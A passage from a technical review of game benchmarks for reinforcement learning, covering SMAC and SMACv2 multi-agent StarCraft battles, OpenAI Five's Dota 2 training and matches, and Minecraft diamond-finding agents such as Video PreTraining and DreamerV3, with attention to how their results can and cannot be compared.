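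| Result of the open-loop agents | Battles |
|---|---|
| As good as normal agents, with MAPPO | 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side; the same with a colossus added; 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side |
| Clearly worse than normal agents, but still a high win rate | 8 marines against 9; 27 marines against 30 |
| Good with QMIX | 2 colossi against 64 zerglings, where MAPPO learned nothing; 10 mixed Terran units against 12 |
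| No good policy with either algorithm | 5 marines against 6; 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots; 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots; corridor |

The open-loop agents, which act without observing the battle, failed on only four maps. They did significantly worse than the normal agents overall, so observations do help. But on many SMAC maps, a high win rate is no evidence that a team can react to what happens in a battle.

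The open-loop agents had some information about where enemies were, because SMAC uses action masking for all agents and allows an attack only when the enemy is within range. Their results still count against the benchmark, since the mask contains nothing about an enemy's health or type, or about enemies further away.

In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tested how well another network could predict the Q_team values of trained QMIX teams without seeing the units. The typical error was below 12% of the average value on every map except five marines against six. The time step alone was therefore enough for a fairly good estimate of how a battle was going.

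### Meaningful partial observability

SMAC agents have limited sight, but this matters for teamwork only if one agent sees something that another needs to know. Suppose a baneling, which explodes next to its target, approaches a group of marines from the left. The marine on the left sees it, while the marine on the right does not but has to move now to escape the explosion. The second marine cannot tell this from its own observations, so the team does best if the first marine's behaviour somehow warns it. Ellis and colleagues call this *meaningful partial observability*.

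Some hidden facts do not create a need for teamwork. An enemy may be too far away to affect any agent's decision, an agent may be able to infer the missing fact alone, or nobody on the team may be able to discover it.

In the original SMAC, agents rarely need each other's information because they can see further than they can shoot and the armies start close together. An agent can therefore do well by walking towards any enemy it sees and attacking.

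### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 makes three changes to the battles:

- The game draws the units at random for each battle. A Terran unit, for example, has a 45% chance of being a marine, a 45% chance of being a marauder and a 10% chance of being a medivac, which only heals. Both sides receive the same units, apart from any extra ones on the enemy side.
- Starting positions are also random. The two armies either face each other as mirror images or the agents start in the centre with enemies on all four diagonals.
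- Units have their true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft II, instead of the same ranges for all, except that the attack range is at least two.

The developers chose the probabilities partly to prevent odd strategies. When there were too many banelings, the agents learned to hide in a corner while the enemies blew themselves up.

SMACv2 has 15 standard tasks. Each of the three races plays 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained four algorithms on these tasks for 10 million steps, with three runs each. Algorithms that had scored nearly perfectly on SMAC won roughly half the time when the armies were the same size. When the enemy had extra units, win rates were very low, especially at 20 against 23. All the algorithms struggled most on the Zerg tasks.

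An open-loop agent could not learn a good policy on any of the tasks, so the random changes had fixed the original problem. The prediction experiment gave a similar result. Hiding all information about the units increased the error by at most 7% of the average value on the SMAC maps, but by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps.

Random battles force agents to use their observations, but do not by themselves make agents rely on what their teammates see. Ellis and colleagues therefore added the *extended partial observability challenge*, in which six agents fight five enemies. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it as usual. Every other agent has a probability p of being able to see that enemy later, and the recommended setting is p = 0. At that setting, a stalker may stand next to a colossus and receive no information about it because a teammate spotted it first. The stalker can only guess which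 enemy to attack from its teammates' behaviour.

The challenge also removes the list of available actions, and an impossible attack does nothing. With the list, agents performed about the same whether or not they could see the enemies their teammates had spotted. The researchers think this is because the list encourages agents to attack whenever possible. Without it, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some tasks at p = 1, where everyone can see every enemy in range, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at p = 0 and did about as poorly at p = 0.5.

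### Whether agents need memory

An agent that reacts to its current observation is not open-loop, but it may still not need memory. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents with memory beat agents without it by a large margin on SMACv2 maps, but concluded that a benchmark could require much more use of past observations.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 tasks from several team benchmarks, including SMAC and SMACv2 battles in SMAX, a reimplementation that does not need StarCraft II. For each task, they trained the same algorithm with and without memory and tested whether memory reliably increased the reward. It did in only 43% of the tasks, but this figure covers all the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how many of the StarCraft battles need memory. They also measured whether agents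 depended on their teammates' private information and responded to their past behaviour. Only one group of tasks, simple games with moving particles, passed all the tests throughout, so at least some of the SMAX battles failed at least one test.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent algorithms have improved on the 2022 results but have not solved SMACv2. *MAGIC* (2026) introduced a method that rewards agents for influencing their teammates in useful ways. In the Protoss task with five units on each side, the method won 66.5% of battles on average over five runs, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX. On five maps from the original SMAC, it won between 83% and 98%.

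Nobody knows the highest possible win rate, so it is unclear how much room for improvement remains. Some random starts may be close to unwinnable, for example when enemies surround the agents. *MASTARS* (2026), which trains agents on recorded battles, reports that the policies used to collect its SMACv2 recordings still won well under 100% of their battles.

Other papers from 2026 test different parts of the benchmark. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only the three tasks with five units on each side, while *MUTE* (2026) uses 10 against 10. *QSIM* (2026) tests Terran and Protoss but leaves out the Zerg, which Ellis and colleagues had found hardest. *STAIRS-Former* (2026) includes battles of three against three, which is not a standard size. A paper can therefore report the best result on SMACv2 without using the same battles as competing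 papers.

Papers also disagree about what to measure. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new method earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often, and argues that reward is the better measure because agents learn to maximise it. This is a fair way to compare learning algorithms, but SMAC's designers defined the goal as winning and offered the detailed reward only to help agents learn. A team can earn more reward by doing more damage in battles it still loses.

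### Game versions and altered rules

Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change SMAC's maps, observations, time limits or enemy strength. They could not keep the game constant, because Blizzard updates StarCraft II. On SMAC's code page, WhiRL, the Oxford research group that developed the benchmark, warns that results are not always comparable between versions of the game. The original experiments used version 4.6.2, while many users had 4.10. WhiRL also tells researchers not to compare new results with the outdated data from the original runs.

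Researchers nevertheless used both versions of the game. *DFAC Framework* (2021) used 4.10. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) used 4.6.2, which it calls the difficult version, because the benchmark's designers had used that version to sort the maps into easy and hard. According to the paper, algorithms should rank much the same on 4.10. Even if that is right, the win rates in the two papers can't be compared directly. An algorithm that wins 80% of its games on the easier version is not necessarily better than one that wins 70% on the harder version.

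Gorsane and colleagues collected the win rates that different papers reported for QMIX and found large differences on several maps. On the map where ten mixed Terran units fight twelve, the game version and the length of training explained part of the gap. Papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they mentioned, still reported different win rates, so unreported details must also have affected the results.

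Some researchers changed the benchmark's rules. In *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced TACO, a method in which agents share information early in training and gradually learn to do without it. They reported state-of-the-art performance in SMACv2, but according to their appendix, they removed the random teams and gave both sides only stalkers, in battles of 5 against 6, 10 against 12 and 20 against 23. They did this because, they wrote, agents find it hard to develop a stable way of communicating when the team keeps changing.

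The random starting positions and true ranges remained, so the task was still harder to memorise than SMAC. But Ellis and colleagues had found that random units and random positions together explained the difficulty of SMACv2. TACO beat the other methods on Li and colleagues' maps, where all the methods faced the same rules, but its results can't be compared with results on the standard tasks.

The choice of maps can be just as important. SMAC's software includes 23 maps, compared with 14 in the original paper, and researchers have not agreed on which to report. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original data for all 14 maps and confirmed that QMIX was better than VDN. They then kept only six of the maps, a normal number for a paper at the time, with two from each level of difficulty. On those six, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

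### Tuning mistaken for better algorithms

Several groups relaxed QMIX's rule about combining values and reported that their variants did better on SMAC. Hu and colleagues examined the code and found that the variants also differed from QMIX in many smaller ways. They then tuned these details in QMIX without changing its central idea.

| Battle | QMIX before tuning | QMIX after tuning |
|---|---|---|
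| 5 marines against 6 | 84% | 90% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 56% | 100% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 3% | 93% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0% | 93% |
| Corridor | 0% | 100% |

On the corridor map, changing only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised the win rate by 100 percentage points. With the hydralisks, the agents gained 38 points when they made frequent random moves for the first 500,000 steps instead of the first 100,000. Extending this period to a million steps made training collapse.

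Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately for each battle, which inflates these figures. In a fairer comparison, they used two of the maps to choose one group of settings for each algorithm, then tested the algorithms on nine StarCraft maps and a hunting game. QMIX averaged 94.9%. Three variants meant to improve on it scored between 90.5% and 92.7%, and even VDN, which only adds up the agents' values, scored 91.2%.

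A fourth variant, LICA, scored only 29.2%, but this is weaker evidence against the algorithm. Hu and colleagues had shrunk one of its networks from about 30 million parameters to 389,000 to make the networks similar in size, and this may have hurt its performance.

The differences between the best algorithms were much smaller than the differences between good and bad settings for one algorithm. A new method can look like a breakthrough if its developers tune it carefully and compare it with a poorly tuned QMIX.

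To make such comparisons more reliable, Gorsane and colleagues proposed that researchers train each algorithm ten times, give every algorithm the same computing budget for tuning, and report both reward and win rate. They also recommended testing the best version from each training run on 320 new battles. Machado and colleagues had warned against reporting the best score on Atari, but testing on new battles removes much of the luck in choosing the best version. Gorsane and colleagues also want benchmark designers to set a fixed list of tasks. SMACv2 has such a list, but researchers still choose from it as they like.

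## Dota 2 and OpenAI Five

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, also requires teamwork, but its matches last about 45 minutes. Two teams of five have bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps keep marching towards each base. Players earn gold by killing them and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. As in StarCraft II, the game has fog of war, but teammates share what they see.

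OpenAI trained an agent called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. In April 2019, the agent beat the reigning world champion team, OG. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the agent was trained and the parts of the game that OpenAI left out.

### What the agent saw and did

Instead of screen images, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game for each decision, such as the position, health and speed of up to 189 units. The game withheld anything hidden by the fog, and if an enemy hero disappeared into it, the agent kept receiving the last values it had seen. OpenAI chose this input because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The agent got all this information at once, while a person has to move the camera and click through menus to find it. The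 researchers believed that this did not distort the comparison with people much, but they reported no experiment on it.

The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, which makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match. A decision consisted of a main action, such as attacking or casting a spell, and up to three details: a target unit, a point on a nine-by-nine grid, and a delay of up to three frames. With at most 30 main actions, this gives

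30 × 189 × 81 × 4 = 1,837,080

combinations, most of which are invalid or meaningless at any given moment. In the games against OG, the researchers counted the actions that were really available and found an average of 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) had given 170,000 possible actions, of which about 1,000 were valid on average. As in StarCraft II, the number depends heavily on how one counts.

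OpenAI Five took 217 milliseconds on average to react to new events, slightly less than the 250 milliseconds typical of people. An early version reacted in 80 milliseconds. When OpenAI slowed it to 200 milliseconds in July 2018, it saw no change in how the agent played and credited the agent's strength to teamwork rather than reflexes.

Copies of one network with about 159 million parameters controlled the five heroes, one copy per hero. The copies had separate memories but received nearly identical observations, so the meaningful partial observability that SMACv2 was designed to test hardly arose.

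### Self-play and shaped rewards

OpenAI Five started with random play and learned from games against itself. It faced its latest version in 80% of its training games and an older version in the other 20%, to guard against forgetting. Each time it beat an older version, that version became a less likely opponent. Unlike AlphaStar, it did not train against a league of specialised opponents or learn by imitating people.

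The learning algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a relative of A3C that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Winning earned each hero 5 points. OpenAI added smaller rewards for things that players generally consider good, a practice called *reward shaping*. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold, while destroying one of the enemy's outer towers gave everyone on the team 2.25. The researchers then adjusted these rewards:

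- They subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss.
- They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. Heroes grow so strong that the late game would otherwise have dominated training.
- They shared rewards among teammates according to a setting called *team spirit*, written τ:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward

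Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn none, so the team average is 1. If τ, the weight on the team average, is 0.3, the first hero receives 3.8 points and each of the others 0.3. If τ is 1, all five receive 1 point. OpenAI started with τ at 0.3, because early in training agents learn to fight faster when each hero's reward depends mainly on its own actions, and later raised it to 1.

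The discount factor also rose, from about 0.998 to about 0.9998, which lengthened the horizon from one minute of play to 14 minutes. The researchers expected an agent to plan long-term only once it already played well. When they resumed a trained agent's training with a longer horizon, it won more often, though the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

In a small experiment, OpenAI removed the shaped rewards and left only the win or loss as the reward. The agent learned far more slowly but still consistently beat a bot with hand-written rules. DeepMind's 2017 StarCraft II agents had done much worse with a win-or-loss reward, but the game, algorithm and amount of training all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

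### Surgery

OpenAI Five trained from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, during which Valve changed the game repeatedly and OpenAI kept adding heroes, items and inputs. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the researchers used *surgery*, a set of methods for transferring a trained network to a new version of the network or the game without losing skill. They did this more than twenty times.

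The simplest case is a new input, for instance a timer that shows when the next creeps will appear. If a layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W, surgery adds a column of zeros for the new input x′:

W·x + 0·x′ = W·x

Because the weights for a new input start at zero, the enlarged network plays exactly as before. If the input is useful, training gradually moves those weights away from zero. Doubling the size of the network's memory was harder, because new memory cells with zero weights would all have stayed identical. OpenAI gave them small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill.

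Some changes affected the game itself. A hand-written rule originally controlled "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When the researchers gave the network control of it all at once, the agent used it badly and then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player used it badly. After that, they introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of affected training games from 0% to 100%, and went back if the agent's skill dropped. Surgery could not remove parts of the network, so obsolete inputs stayed, set to constant values.

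To check the effects of surgery, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against that agent. Surgery had thus let OpenAI avoid restarting but produced a weaker agent. The difference in computation is somewhat misleading, because Rerun's settings came from the lessons of the longer run.

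Rerun also had trouble with Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. Rerun's agents got worse once they began to use it, and their skill kept improving only when the researchers repeated the run without it. This had not happened to OpenAI Five, which first encountered the item months into its training. The order in which the game's features were introduced seems to have mattered, which makes the original result harder to reproduce, even for its own developers.

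### Restrictions and scripted parts

The match against OG used the following limits:

| Part of the game | What OpenAI did | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heroes | Allowed 17 of 117 | New heroes did not reach professional level in time |
| Illusion Rune, Helm of the Dominator, Manta Style, Necronomicon | Excluded them | They let a player control several units, which would have complicated the agent's controls |
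| Buying items and upgrading abilities | Used fixed lists | Left over from early versions |
| Managing the inventory and the courier, which delivers items | Used hand-written rules | Left over from early versions |
| Choosing heroes before the match | Used a separate search program | The agent's own predictions made a trained chooser unnecessary |

OpenAI started with a few learned actions and added more over time. Each addition took engineering work and could destabilise training, since the agent might quickly learn never to use the new action. The company believed the agent would have played better with less scripting, but stopped adding actions once the agent was beating the best players.

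The hero limit matters most. According to OpenAI (2019), the team trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players and were still improving, but too slowly for the match. The later paper, however, suggests that a larger pool would need only about 20% more training time, based on a test comparing 80 heroes with 17. That test covered only early training, and its evaluation games used just five heroes. It shows that adding heroes does little harm to the agent's play with the original ones, but gives little evidence of how well the agent would learn the rest.

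The small pool also helped the agent choose its heroes. Two teams can pick their line-ups from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways, and OpenAI calculated the agent's predicted chance of winning for each one beforehand. With 117 heroes, they could do so in about 22 quadrillion ways. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that its hero limit made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, where teams choose from the full list.

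An earlier restriction had shaped the agent's whole style of play. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas a team normally shares one that enemies can kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly brought healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to a single courier six days before the agent played professionals at The International, the game's world championship. The agent lost both games, although OpenAI did not attribute the losses to the courier change.

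### Matches and cost

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Game version | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Five players in the top 0.05% | 2–1 | 7.16 | Five couriers; the audience chose the agent's heroes in game three |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 7.16 | Five couriers |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0–2 | 7.19 | One courier; a third party chose the heroes |
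| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 7.19 | One courier |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 7.19 and 7.20 | Both teams had the same heroes in two games |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 7.20d | Teams swapped their chosen heroes in one game |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 7.21d | Teams chose from 17 heroes |

The third game on August 5 shows how much depended on the choice of heroes. The audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for the agent, whose predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before the game started (OpenAI, 2018).

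OG had won The International in 2018, but Irpan (2019) noted in a blog post the day after the match that one ranking now placed the team only 11th in the world. He thought this hardly mattered, since an agent that plays at a semi-professional level mostly needs more training to reach the top. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* wrongly places the victory at The International 2018, where OpenAI Five lost both games.

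Two games are too few to show whether people could learn to exploit the agent, so OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, since people often gave up when they were behind or disliked the line-up, but the win rate without those games is still 99.0%. This is stronger evidence that the agent is hard to exploit than AlphaStar's 90 anonymous games provide for AlphaStar, because people knew they were playing an AI and could try again, although four days gave them little time to find weaknesses.

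By the match against OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure covers only the graphics processors that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Choosing the agent's actions and running the games accounted for about 30% each. OpenAI reported that the agent had 45,000 years of playing experience, more than 400,000 times the usual 38 days on Atari.

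This is partly because the agent used each piece of experience about once. DQN could learn from old frames many times, but in OpenAI's early-training experiments, reusing data two or three times could halve learning speed.

### A private scale on a moving game

OpenAI needed to measure progress more often than it could arrange matches against professionals, so it used TrueSkill. In this rating system, a random agent scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. OpenAI kept 83 reference agents with fixed ratings, mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five. The weakest played at random, and the strongest, rated 254, was the version that beat OG. About every two hours, the current agent played 750 games against reference agents of similar strength and received a new rating.

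Rating agents by their games against reference agents was a good way to see whether training was working, but it has weaknesses as a benchmark. The reference agents were private, so an outside laboratory could not place its own agent on the scale. The game also kept changing, so OpenAI had to run old agents on the newest version, with heroes and items they had not trained with. OpenAI acknowledged that this inflated the ratings of newer agents, and warned that the final agent's 99.9% win rate against the August 2018 agent was biased upward for the same reason.

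The match results don't provide a consistent scale either, because the opponents, the rules and often the game version changed between matches. OpenAI retired the agent as a competitor in April 2019. Later agents can't play it under the old rules, so nobody can say whether a newer method would do better. AlphaStar Unplugged avoids this problem by using fixed data and opponents.

### Open environments and later results

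Volunteers and universities have built open tools for Dota 2, but none comes with a result comparable to OpenAI's. *DotaService* lets a program play the game step by step, and *DotaClient* adds a self-play training system, though its demonstrations show only one hero against another. One training machine running *DotaClient* processes about 1,000 steps a second. If each step is one decision, that machine would need about 340 years to process as much play as OpenAI Five did in training. *DotaClient*'s code was last changed in March 2019, according to its Ecosyste.ms page.

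*Dota2 Gym Environment* (Delaunay, 2021) offers the full choice of heroes with no scripted logic, but reports no games against strong players. Its code last changed in May 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dota2env* page. Malmö University provides Windows-only software that lets a Python program control all five heroes (*Overall workflow of the framework*). The university's challenge is to beat the built-in AI as quickly as possible (*Strategy tips for building your Dota 2 bot*).

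The closest result comes from Honor of Kings, a similar game popular in China, where Tencent's researchers trained agents for five-player matches. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies OpenAI Five's pool of 17 heroes as its main limitation, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a pool of 40 for the Tencent system. The larger pool is progress, but the two systems never played each other and their games have different heroes and rules, so their strength can't be compared.

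*LOLPlay* (Yu, November 2026) introduced a benchmark in League of Legends, another game of this kind. General-purpose AI models play from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard while the game keeps running. They attempt 36 short tasks, such as buying a certain item within seven minutes, rather than full matches. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 25% of the tasks, while two experienced players completed all of them between the two of them.

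No model killed an enemy hero or helped a teammate kill one in the LOLPlay tasks that required it, even though the computer opponents were set to beginner level. At its fastest setting, GPT-6 Astra took about 7.5 seconds to respond, enough time for OpenAI Five to make 56 decisions. More reasoning did not help, partly because longer answers left time for fewer responses. OpenAI Five received the game as a list of numbers and trained for months on that one game. The models in LOLPlay had neither advantage, so their scores do not show that agents have become worse at such games since 2019.

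## Minecraft and the diamond task

StarCraft II and Dota 2 matches end with a winner, which gives researchers a measure of success. Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, has no score and no opponent, so researchers have to choose a goal. Many chose finding a diamond, a rare item that lies deep underground. Several agents have found diamonds since 2021, but under such different rules that their success rates can't be compared directly.

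### Twelve items in order

Minecraft shows the player a world of one-metre blocks in first person. The game generates a new world at random for each episode, so an agent can't succeed by replaying a fixed sequence of moves, as the Brute did on Atari. Most of the world is out of sight at any moment, behind the player or underground. Microsoft's Project Malmo opened the game to AI researchers in 2016.

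A player who starts with nothing must make an iron pickaxe before mining a diamond. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and uses planks to make sticks and a crafting table. With these, the player makes a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. The player uses cobblestone to make both a stone pickaxe for mining iron ore and a furnace for smelting the ore into ingots, then makes the iron pickaxe from ingots and sticks. The chain has twelve items, including the diamond.

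Small error rates compound over such a chain. An agent that completed each of the twelve steps 90% of the time would get a diamond in 28% of attempts, while one that completed each step 60% of the time would get one in 0.2%.

Finding the diamond is the last and longest step. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that skilled players, at 20 actions a second, need a median of 970 actions to make a crafting table and 2,790 to make stone tools. After making an iron pickaxe, they often need more than 10,000 further actions to find a diamond. At this speed, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of only five seconds, so researchers usually reward it for obtaining the earlier items as well.

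### The MineRL competitions

Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) proposed the diamond task as a public contest in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*. They were concerned that the best results in reinforcement learning required increasing amounts of game experience, which fewer and fewer laboratories could afford. To help agents learn from less experience, they released a dataset of human play with over 60 million pairs of game states and player actions.

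No team obtained a diamond in the first year, according to the organisers' *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In 2020, the organisers scrambled the observations and actions into numbers with no readable meaning so that participants could not write rules by hand.

*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes the third contest, which had two tracks. The research track kept the strict rules. An agent could train on at most 8 million steps, about four and a half days of play, using one graphics card for four days. The organisers retrained the finalists' code on their own server, in worlds the teams had not seen. An episode ended after 15 minutes, or earlier if the agent died or obtained a diamond.

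The score for each item rose from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond, for a total of 1,571 across the whole chain. The winning team, X3, averaged 76.97 points without finding a diamond. Many agents failed at the wooden pickaxe. To make one, a player has to put down the crafting table, look at it and give a single command. An agent needs to do this only once per episode, so it gets little practice, although a programmer could write the rule in one line.

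The introductory track allowed such rules, and any amount of training, as long as teams did not modify the game environment. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, built an agent that found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The team designed 20 useful actions by hand, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and added its own rewards. It trained the agent with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the research limit. The team's score of 645.55 was the best of several submissions, but its final agent averaged a little over 560.

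X3 came second in this track with an agent that mostly followed a hand-written plan and used learning only to chop trees. The agent found a diamond in 10% of episodes. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that simple engineering for a specific game can beat more general methods, and they did not consider the two tracks' scores comparable.

### Video PreTraining

Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave their agent nearly the same controls as a person. It saw only the screen, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels, and moved the mouse and pressed keys 20 times a second. To make a pickaxe, it had to open a menu and drag the materials into place. Getting a single log required holding the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An untrained agent with a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

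The researchers therefore started with imitation. The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keys and mouse movements, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*. This network infers what the player did at a given moment from the frames before and after it. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one, because the later frames show its result.

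The inverse dynamics model then labelled about 70,000 hours of web video with actions. A second network learned from the labelled video to choose each action based only on what had happened so far. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors. The network could chop trees and sometimes make a crafting table, averaging 0.19 tables an hour compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on videos of the first few minutes of new games improved its early play.

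Finally, the agent trained with reinforcement learning for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, with rewards for 15 items. As with AlphaStar, a penalty discouraged it from behaving too differently from the imitating network. Without the penalty, it learned to collect only the first four items, probably because it forgot later skills, such as smelting, before it could use them.

The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found a diamond in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same ten minutes. But it made a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds, in only 2.5% of episodes, compared with 12% for people. An agent that started from random play never learned to collect logs reliably.

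### DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds without human recordings. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

DreamerV3 consists of three networks. The *world model* compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* estimates the return. The actor and critic practise on sequences of about 15 steps that the world model imagines, so the agent gets much more practice than it could from the game alone. The critic learns from the following estimate of the return:

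Rₜ = rₜ + γ·cₜ·[(1 − λ)·vₜ + λ·Rₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. The parameter λ, set to 0.95, determines the relative weight of the imagined future and the critic's estimate. The discount factor γ is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of Minecraft. Finding a diamond takes far longer, so the rewards along the way matter.

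The agent received a 64-by-64 picture, its inventory, its health and a few other numbers. It could make an item with a single command instead of using a menu. Hafner and colleagues also changed several rules:

- They used a block-breaking setting that spared the agent from holding down a key for a long time. They took it from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), a study in which an agent practised the items it was currently making progress on.
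- They kept the jump key pressed for 200 milliseconds, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
- They let the episode continue after the agent broke diamond ore. The original environment stopped at that moment, often before the diamond had reached the inventory, so the agent got no reward.

The agent earned one point for each of the twelve items, and gained or lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it regained or lost. Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond, but at the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. An agent could succeed this rarely and still find a diamond during training, because 100 million steps allow at least 2,800 half-hour episodes.

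Training took nine days on one graphics processor. The agent played 64 copies of the game at once and gained about 58 days of experience. A report in Scientific American describes this as about nine days of continuous play, but nine days was the training time.

### Comparing the three diamonds

| | WinOrGoHome, 2021 | Video PreTraining, 2022 | DreamerV3, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Last four 64-by-64 images, inventory, blocked actions | 128-by-128 image only | 64-by-64 image, inventory, health and other numbers |
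| Actions | 20 designed by hand | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with crafting commands |
| Block-breaking | Rules barred teams from changing the game | Normal, 60 steps for a log | Changed to avoid long key presses |
| Human data | None mentioned | 1,962 hours of recorded play, 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Rewards on the way | The team's own design | 15 items, some in bulk | 12 items, one point each |
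| Episode length | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Training by reinforcement | 2.5 billion frames (4 years) | 16.8 billion frames (27 years) | 100 million frames (58 days) |
| Diamonds | 21 in 100 episodes | Almost 20% of episodes | 0.4% of episodes; all ten agents found one |

DreamerV3 had the lowest success rate, even though its episodes were the longest. It had far less experience than the other two and no human examples. Video PreTraining had by far the hardest controls and the most data. Each project can therefore be seen as an advance on the others, depending on whether a reader cares most about reliability, realistic controls or the amount of data.

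The controls probably made a large difference. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that began with random play could not reliably collect a log. Under DreamerV3's rules, three older algorithms also began with random play and averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points, and some of their agents reached the iron pickaxe. The two experiments also differed in their rewards and networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the controls, but they suggest that the easier interface let ordinary methods get past the first item.

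The claim that DreamerV3 was the first to find diamonds "from scratch" also needs some qualification. Kanervisto and colleagues mention no human recordings in their description of WinOrGoHome either, though it had knowledge of Minecraft built into its actions and rewards. Hafner and colleagues used less such knowledge, but their crafting commands, changed rules and twelve rewards also made the task easier. Their result is still impressive, because their three comparison algorithms found no diamonds under the same conditions.

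In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap changed the task again with Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds only from recorded data, without practising in the real game. They put DreamerV3's experience at 1,400 hours and Video PreTraining's at 194,000. The second figure matches the 14 billion frames in the main text of OpenAI's Video PreTraining paper, but the appendix gives 16.8 billion frames, or about 233,000 hours.

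### One configuration for eight domains

The diamond task was only one part of the DreamerV3 study. Hafner and colleagues used the same learning settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, DeepMind Lab and simulated robots. DreamerV3 did better than most of the algorithms they compared it with, which other researchers had tuned for each domain. On DeepMind Lab, it outperformed two strong agents that had ten times as much experience. Fixed settings are useful because tuning takes a lot of computation, especially in a slow game like Minecraft.

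One obstacle to using the same settings everywhere is that rewards differ greatly in size. Instead of clipping them, as DQN did, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with functions related to

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

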